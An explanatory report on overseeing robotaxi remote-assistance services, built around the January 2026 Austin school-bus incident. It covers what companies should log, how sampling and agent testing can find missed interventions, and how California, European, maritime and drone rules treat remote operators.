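Each of the 70 agents may answer only the kinds of request Waymo has certified them for, and some belong to a team that deals with collisions, towing and the police. These events take much longer to handle than a question about traffic cones. In an Austin case described by Axios, a police officer in contact with Waymo needed nearly a minute to switch off a car's automatic driving and move it out of the way, and the whole episode lasted almost three minutes.

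The ratio may also be out of date. In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 of Waymo's cars. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that this is nearly three-quarters of the cars the company owns, which implies a fleet of about 3,900.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The inquiry concerns school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended.

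According to the NTSB, the federal safety board, an empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hit.

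The car's request was a true alert, because it needed someone to confirm that it should stay where it was. The agent's wrong answer counts as a missed intervention, and the car then made an error by acting on it. In most missed interventions, help comes too late or not at all, but here the car was already doing the right thing, so a slower answer might have done less harm.

All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that. The assurance is probably sounder when the car can check the advice against its own sensors. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In its letter, Waymo cites a video of a car that delayed a suggested route because of a cyclist. But a car requests help on whether a bus has active signals because its own classification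 is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe in combination. In Austin, each was in a position to stop the other's mistake, but neither did.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether the connection was slow, but neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan. The car had already stopped for the bus before it contacted the agent, so a lag of a fraction of a second would hardly have hidden the signals. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see. Its account is preliminary, and by September 2026 the agency had not announced a probable cause.

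Counting answered requests or measuring the agent's speed would not have revealed a problem, because the agent answered the car's request and the car continued without a crash. The case came to light because the school district reported it, and the district's bus had cameras that film passing vehicles.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses with a software update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. All the affected cars had the new software by mid-November 2025, two months before the wrong answer.

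Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations came after that update, which is why NHTSA opened its new inquiry on 9 November 2026. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. The remedy depends partly on how many involved a remote agent, which the published accounts don't show. Software that recognises buses better will not help much if the car still acts on an agent's wrong answer.

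According to St-Pierre, Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is weak evidence that the violations have stopped, because a citation requires a witness and schools close for the summer. NHTSA reasoned more cautiously when it opened its first investigation in October 2025. It was examining one incident, but judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

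### What to log

A company, or a regulator with access to its records, can start an audit with the log instead of waiting for a school district to complain.

| What to log | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|
| When the car first had difficulty, sent its request, got an agent's attention, received an answer and acted | Whether the car, the queue or the agent was slow |
| The question, the answer, and the car's own best guess | Which answers changed what the car would have done |
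| The pictures on the agent's screen | Whether the agent misread good evidence or had poor evidence |
| Whether the car accepted, delayed or rejected the answer, or solved the problem first | How often cars reject wrong advice |
| Requests waiting, agents logged in, and the agent's time on shift | Whether errors rise with load or tiredness |
| What the car and nearby traffic did in the next minute | Whether the answer did harm |

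When an operator monitors ships, the log also needs to record which ship was on the main display, and what the software planned to do at the moment of each override.

Existing logs may have gaps. Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the assistance tool, so the recording can't show how long the truck had already waited. After a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to agents, although it does record their screens.

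The fourth row could settle the dispute about bad advice. If reviewers find 100 wrong answers and the cars acted on 60 of them, the safeguard stopped 40 per cent of them. No company has published this figure.

### Looking for misses that nobody reported

The internal checks described in the letters mostly start from a request or an incident. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests, and May Mobility searches its database for sessions that agents could have handled better. Neither check would find a car that drove past a bus without requesting help.

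To find such cases, the auditor has to sample driving for which there was no request. Suppose reviewers watch 300 randomly chosen encounters with stopped school buses and find no violations. If the true rate of violations were *p*, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − *p*)^300

If *p* is 1 per cent, this is 4.9 per cent. So a clean sample of 300 rules out only rates above about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week, the clean sample is still compatible with ten violations a week.

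The rule is less reassuring for ordinary driving, where 300 ten-minute clips add up to only 50 vehicle-hours. If none contains a miss, the rate could still be 3 in 50 vehicle-hours, or 60 per 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 per 1,000 vehicle-hours, reviewers would need 3,000 vehicle-hours without a miss. Watching that much footage would take 300 hours even at ten times normal speed.

It therefore makes sense to look harder where trouble is likely, such as near schools when buses are running, at railway crossings, and around emergency vehicles. The auditor must then weight the results. Suppose the fleet drives 10,000 hours without a request, 200 of them in risky places, and reviewers watch 100 hours of each kind:

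| | Risky places | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Hours driven | 200 | 9,800 |
| Hours watched | 100 | 100 |
| Misses found | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated misses in total | 8 | 0 |

The best estimate is eight misses, but by the rule of three, the other 9,800 hours could contain up to 294 more. Sampling risky places is good for finding examples to learn from, but only a large sample of ordinary driving can show that misses are rare in ordinary driving.

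Outside reports can show what share of incidents the company's own search finds. Suppose the company's software flags 20 illegal passes in its recordings, cameras on the buses catch 15, and 5 passes are on both lists. The software found a third of the passes the cameras caught. If it found the same share of all passes, there were about 60. This assumes that the passes the cameras catch are no easier for the software to find than the rest. Blatant violations are likely to be on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

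### Testing agents and reviewing their answers

The company can test agents by sending them recordings of past events as if they were live requests. The correct answers are known, and the system must block the agents' replies from reaching any car. Waymo already trains agents on playback of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations, so material for such tests already exists.

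Half of the school-bus recordings might show active signals and half not, so that the company can measure both misses and false alarms. If 200 agents each get five recordings of each kind, the company has 1,000 cases with active signals. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to judge the service, but five cases are far too few to estimate one agent's miss rate.

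Test cases also take up agents' time. A company that inserts them only in quiet moments will measure how well idle agents perform, so it must also insert some during busy periods and withdraw a test if a real request is waiting. Like simulator practice, frequent test cases with real trouble will probably make agents more ready to act, so the company should keep the tests going once it starts.

**Blind review.** Test cases cover only situations that somebody thought to include. To check other situations, reviewers can judge a random sample of real answers using the two-step method described earlier for labelling cases. They first decide from what the agent saw at the time, then watch the full recording. They should make the first decision without knowing the agent's answer.

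If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, a random 1,000 will contain about ten wrong ones, and the 95 per cent range for the true rate will run from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem than this sampling error. A reviewer who is wrong about 2 per cent of cases will disagree with roughly 20 correct answers as well as the 10 wrong ones, so the error rate will seem three times as high as it is. Other reviewers should therefore decide every disagreement, again without knowing which answer was the agent's.

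**Needless answers.** Reviewers can't easily tell whether a car would have solved the problem without help, but the company could find out by experiment. It could delay the answer by ten seconds for a random share of low-risk requests, from cars that are stopped safely with nobody behind them. If 70 per cent of those cars solve the problem in that time, about 70 per cent of prompt answers to similar requests save less than ten seconds. Comparing requests that happened to wait a long time with those that didn't would be less reliable, because long waits occur at busy times, when the traffic may also be harder to handle.

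### Figures to report together

Any figure published alone can mislead, because a company can improve it by making another one worse. In this invented example, a company raised its alert threshold at the end of March, so its cars sent operators fewer alerts.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 vehicle-hours | 900 | 600 |
| Median wait | 4 s | 3 s |
| Wait exceeded by 1% of requests | 70 s | 25 s |
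| Share of agents busy in the busiest 15 minutes | 85% | 55% |
| Unnecessary interventions per 1,000 vehicle-hours | 40 | 22 |
| Missed interventions per 1,000 vehicle-hours | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Missed alerts per 1,000 vehicle-hours, from sampling | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Every measure improved except the one in the last row. Agents answered faster, interfered less and made fewer mistakes, but cases that went without the help they needed rose from 3.0 to 5.4 per 1,000 vehicle-hours. A company that never samples driving in which vehicles did not request help would have missed this increase and seen only the month's improvements.

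The last row is also the least certain. If reviewers watched 3,000 vehicle-hours each month, they would have found 3 missed alerts in March and 12 in April. If nothing had changed between the two months, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 28 times. The company should publish the number of hours reviewed so that readers can judge how certain the result is.

Waiting times should be given as percentiles because an average hides long waits. Peak load needs its own row because a service can be quiet all month and fail in one evening, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Separate figures for each city and type of request would be better still, since a rise in wrong answers about school buses could go unnoticed among thousands of easy questions.

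### What the rules require

Very little of this is required. In spring 2026, Markey's office reported that it had found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must now report, including collisions, mileage, certain system failures and "vehicle immobilizations". The list does not include the number of vehicles per remote agent, how long requests wait, or how often agents are wrong.

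An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, either in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars of the same make were stuck at the same time. This helps outsiders, who previously depended on news reports and social media. But the definition leaves out cars that wait a long time for an answer and then drive on. In the San Francisco power cut, at most about 64 of the 1,593 long stops would have counted as immobilisations, and the school-bus case would not have counted.

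California also abolished the reports of "disengagements", in which companies with test permits listed each time a person or a fault ended automatic driving. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports mixed precautionary and routine interventions with serious ones and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which leaves out most unnecessary interventions.

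California requires companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules that Zhou and the committee describe set no such limit for requests from the cars themselves. The state can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state could use that power to reduce the number of cars per agent after something has gone wrong.

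European rules cover the operator's job in more detail. According to Kröger and Brettin, German and Swiss law requires the operator to check the manoeuvre that a stopped vehicle proposes before it sets off again. Some rules describe the operator's training and licence in detail but are vague about the limits of the job. Kröger and Brettin note that, depending on the company's operating concept, one operator may have to support several vehicles at once, perhaps in conditions they have not been trained for.

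The international convention on training and watchkeeping at sea covers people who serve on board. The International Maritime Organization does not plan for a binding code on autonomous ships to take effect before 2032. Norway has so far decided case by case how many ships one operator may supervise. American rules for small drones set the strictest limit, allowing a pilot to fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver.

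None of the requirements in this table limits how often an operator may miss a needed intervention or make an unnecessary one.

| Rules | Vehicles per operator | Operator's performance |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules, road | No standard | No standard |
| California, road | Not in the required reports | Training; 30 seconds to answer emergency officials |
| EU, Germany and Switzerland, road | Several possible, depending on the company's concept | Qualifications in some detail, tasks only vaguely |
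| Ships | No binding international limit; case by case in Norway | Watchkeeping convention covers only people on board |
| US small drones | One, unless the regulator grants a waiver | Pilot must pass a knowledge test |
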